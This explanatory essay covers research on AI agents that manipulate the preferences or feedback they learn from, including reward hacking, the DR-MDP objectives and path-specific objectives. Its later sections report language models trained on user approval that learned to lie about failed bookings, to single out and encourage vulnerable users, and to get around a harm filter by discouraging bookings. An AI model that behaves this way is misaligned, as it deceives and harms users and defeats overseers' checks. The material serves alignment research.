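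Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models on two-step tasks in which the first step could set up a reward hack in the second. They report that, across their three settings, MONA prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, without the overseer having to detect them. MONA doesn't protect against tampering that increases reward within a single step. In the apple example, even a completely short-sighted agent that asks about the action it has just taken reads 10 for pushing the block and 1 for collecting.

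## Learning from people whose preferences the agent can change

The child in the parent example can't change what either parent wants. Even a mother who gives in to a threat keeps her own opinion. Now suppose the child spends a year telling its mother how well bankers live, and this changes her mind. She would sincerely have said "doctor" a year ago, and she sincerely says "banker" today.

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a rule η that specifies the correct reward function in each environment. An environment can include how the mother would respond to a year of praise for banking, because the child doesn't alter that fact about her. But her opinions with and without the praise would both be sincere, and η has to specify which one determines the reward function. The child could know everything about its mother and still not know which opinion to follow.

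### A reward function inside the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. To the state s and the agent's actions a, it adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, meaning whatever affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state and θ change together, with probabilities

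T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can have several scores, one for each state of mind the person might reach.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the agent always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways θ could develop over time. If no available policy does this, they call the person's reward "uninfluenceable".

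Carroll and colleagues use "influenceable" to describe a person, while Armstrong and colleagues' 2020 paper uses it to describe a learning process. In the grid, nothing the child does changes the parents' minds, so the parents are uninfluenceable, but the child's learning process is influenceable when all four environments have equal odds. In Holtman's example of the smiling teacher, the agent changes the person, but its learning process is uninfluenceable.

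### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a believer or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he is a sceptic at the next step. Each Bob has a view on what the system should do, whichever Bob is watching:

| | Sceptical Bob's score | Believing Bob's score |
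|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as a sceptic. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each step. Always showing him the theories converts him, so the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Always doing nothing gets 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing the theories totals 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and the gap keeps growing with more steps.

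Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have. A designer could try to avoid the ambiguity by writing a single reward function that takes Bob's state of mind as an input. But the designer would still have to decide how that function scores each step, and the obvious choice, using Bob's opinion at the time, gives the calculation above.

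### Which Bob to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For Bob, over three steps, they work out as follows. The totals follow from the scores above.

| Objective | What counts | Do nothing | Show theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final | Bob's preferences at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial | Bob's preferences at the start | 30 | −300 |
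| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had if the system had done nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer chooses, here the sceptic's | 30 | −300 |
| Myopic | Bob's current preferences, for the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time scores, but only for policies that leave his preferences to develop naturally | 30 | Not allowed |
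| ParetoUD | Only policies that no reachable Bob likes less than inaction | Allowed | Not allowed |

The final objective gives the system the most freedom, because once the system has converted Bob, he approves of everything it did to convert him. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, where people judge a response after reading it and the response can flatter them or hide things from them. They liken the real-time objective to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. Both analogies rely on idealised assumptions about how the systems work.

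Judging by initial preferences protects Bob's views if he starts as a sceptic, but it would equally protect them if he started as a believer. The system would then keep showing him theories, which scores 300 against −300 for the alternative, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hasn't pursued it. Under the initial objective, his AI assistant motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates it, and being a poet scores −10 per step under his new preferences. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the objective uses only his original preferences. The natural shifts objective gives the same result here, because Derek would have kept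 his ambition without the assistant.

Both objectives are uninfluenceable in the 2020 paper's sense if the agent infers the relevant preferences correctly. No later action can change what Derek wanted at the start or what he would have wanted without the assistant. Counterfactual learning with inaction as the default policy therefore also leads to Derek's unhappy career.

The final objective, by contrast, is riggable in the formal sense. It maps each complete history to a reward function, and the system's policy determines whether that function is the sceptic's or the believer's. With different reward values, the system would even sacrifice reward with certainty. Suppose that, in a single step, doing nothing is worth 1 to the sceptic and 10 to the believer, while showing a theory is worth 0 to the sceptic and 9 to the believer. Bob prefers inaction whether he is a sceptic or a believer, but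 the system scores 9 by showing the theory and converting him, and only 1 by doing nothing.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability). A policy π qualifies if, for every θ the person could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ. The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as good teaching. But a single objecting version is enough to rule a policy out, however slight the objection. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

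They report that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Under ParetoUD and the constrained objective, doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The other objectives require a debatable judgement about whose preferences count.

A second example shows why a formula can't make that judgement from the rewards and transitions alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives a nudge a reward of −100 and inaction a reward of 10. Once energised, she gives them 100 and −100. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, but many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

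Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's scores are right, the real-time total shows that converting him is worth it only if one can add sceptical Bob's scores to believing Bob's. The child's value formula relies on a similar assumption. Sceptical Bob could block his conversion by reporting a bigger loss, but believing Bob could then report a bigger gain, and there would be no way to settle the dispute.

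### Looking less far ahead

Since converting Bob yields a benefit only after three steps, a designer might shorten the system's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that seems to support this. When there are two reward functions and the agent can irreversibly change the person from one to the other, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change if doing so lets it reach a higher average real-time reward than it could otherwise.

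A short planning horizon has risks too. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers distrust later recommendations, so a recommender that plans one step ahead shows it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Influence can also be the better plan only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, influence gives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 per step after that, while inaction gives 1 on every step. Influence is better only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

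Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function a person might have and how the person moves between them. Their examples are hand-built and involve no human data. They argue that assuming this knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because choosing which of a person's reward functions to optimize stays hard even with perfect information.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that the information exists in that form. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that people often form preferences while acting, choosing and answering questions. People value an option more after picking it, particularly if they had no strong view beforehand, and they favour a medical treatment more when its results are described as survival rates instead of death rates. If so, asking people what they want influences what they want, and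 even the polite question in a counterfactual agent's default policy may help to create the mother's answer. Kanwal and Tran propose governing how AI systems affect the way preferences develop, instead of matching a fixed target.

### No credit for changing the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, leaves open which preferences are best and removes the agent's reason to change them. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The agent then gets credit for the effects of its actions along every causal path except those that run through the delicate part. In symbols, if Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, the score of action a is

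U(a, Z(ā))

The calculation sets Z to the value it would have had under ā, while the action keeps its real effects on everything else. With inaction as the default, Bob's Z stays sceptical and every conspiracy theory scores −100. Carroll and colleagues therefore group the method with the natural shifts objective.

A small example shows how this differs from a ban. An agent can take a long path with a reward of 1 or a short path with a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short one. The agent can barge the person into the river without penalty. An ordinary agent does this, takes the short path and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will still be standing there, so barging gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

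Farquhar and colleagues also ran an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. With a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agent does not observe, the path-specific agent averages 0.9, while the ordinary agent, which takes no random actions, gets −1.

The larger test uses a simulated recommender service, built by other researchers, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a neural network chooses articles for a sample of users and earns 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they have seen. At intervals, the training procedure replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Without intervention, this process favours networks that attract predictable users and make them more predictable.

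Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty as fair game. They then scored the networks as if the tastes had developed without them, in three ways:

- The tastes stay as they were at the start.
- They develop as they would under random recommendations.
- Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at each step.

All three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the random-recommendation version slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed as before. The results are averages over 100 runs.

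The drift did not stop. Even a network that recommends at random changes its users, because they come to like what they see, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows them the same topics more often. Removing the credit takes away the motive for changing people, but not the side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call a system "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who knows the trick but stays shut when others fumble with it. People's tastes in this simulation are not stable. Farquhar and colleagues also say that earlier proposals, including counterfactual rewards and decoupled approval, implicitly rely on stability.

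The method also has practical limits. In tasks longer than one step, the designer can't determine from experiments alone how much of an effect runs along each path, and so needs a simulation or further assumptions. The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the mother's opinion is delicate, the child gets no credit for misleading her or for teaching her something useful.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

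Companies have an interest in training language models directly on their users' approval, since the data are free and the users are the customers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could teach a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle. Conversations lasted one or two turns and started from 128,000 prompts across four kinds of situation.

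| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
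| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Every simulated user in this first experiment rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, especially for therapy, where many people value hard truths. So they gave a few of the therapy users background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. These users approved of harmful encouragement, and the others did not.

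When only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to identify and encourage them while treating everyone else properly. When the researchers gave it two users who differed only in character, it gave them opposite advice. The effect also persisted when the background details did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

A simple example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of 90% of encouraging answers and 20% of honest ones, while everyone else does the reverse. Honesty with all users wins approval 88.6% of the time, and encouragement for all wins it 21.4% of the time. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users and is honest with the rest gets 90%. This raises average approval by only 1.4 percentage points over honesty with everyone, but it doesn't lower approval among the other 98%, so nothing in the training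 opposes it.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training, but the safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests were also poor at detecting the behaviour, since training often left the model's scores unchanged, as it did when 2% of users were vulnerable.

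The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point harm scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter missed this more often. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

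When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They note that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and in some cases unethical, and they concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic because its users enjoy the harmful act. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters on factual and coding questions.

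### How close this comes to rigging

The model in these experiments maximises one fixed quantity, the thumbs-up, and never infers a reward function. It can therefore rig a learning process in the formal sense only if we treat the thumbs-up as evidence of what the user wants.

On that reading, the four situations differ. The model that agrees with a user's politics and the model that encourages a vulnerable user's existing wish both respond to opinions the user already holds. They are closer to Holtman's smiling teacher, where the goal is wrong from the start. The booking model changes what the user believes, and the user then sends approval that an informed user would have withheld. This resembles the child who threatens its mother, because the agent's choice determines the answer that counts as correct.

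The advice model is closest to Bob's case. It makes undecided users more likely to try something harmful, and those who try it give better ratings afterwards, so the model gains by changing the person who rates it. The conversations last only two turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

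### Evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "Love" reactions that real users gave to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. A model learned to predict which answers would receive one, and the training combined its prediction with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The predicted reaction sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give that reaction to a refusal. This bias in what people reward is the kind of flawed signal that Williams and colleagues simulated, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot learned to change people.

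Users can also steer what a model learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users who can only rate a model's answers can plant false information in the model, and that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough. It also cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure that links learning from user feedback to sycophancy. This differs from rigging in the formal sense, where the agent influences the feedback.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures whether a model can change what real people think and do, whereas the simulations use other language models in place of people. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India, and some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. The experiments extend tests that Google had reported for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers record how often a model uses manipulative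 tactics and how far the participants' beliefs and behaviour shift. They do not train a model on the participants' approval, which would give it a reason to cause those shifts.
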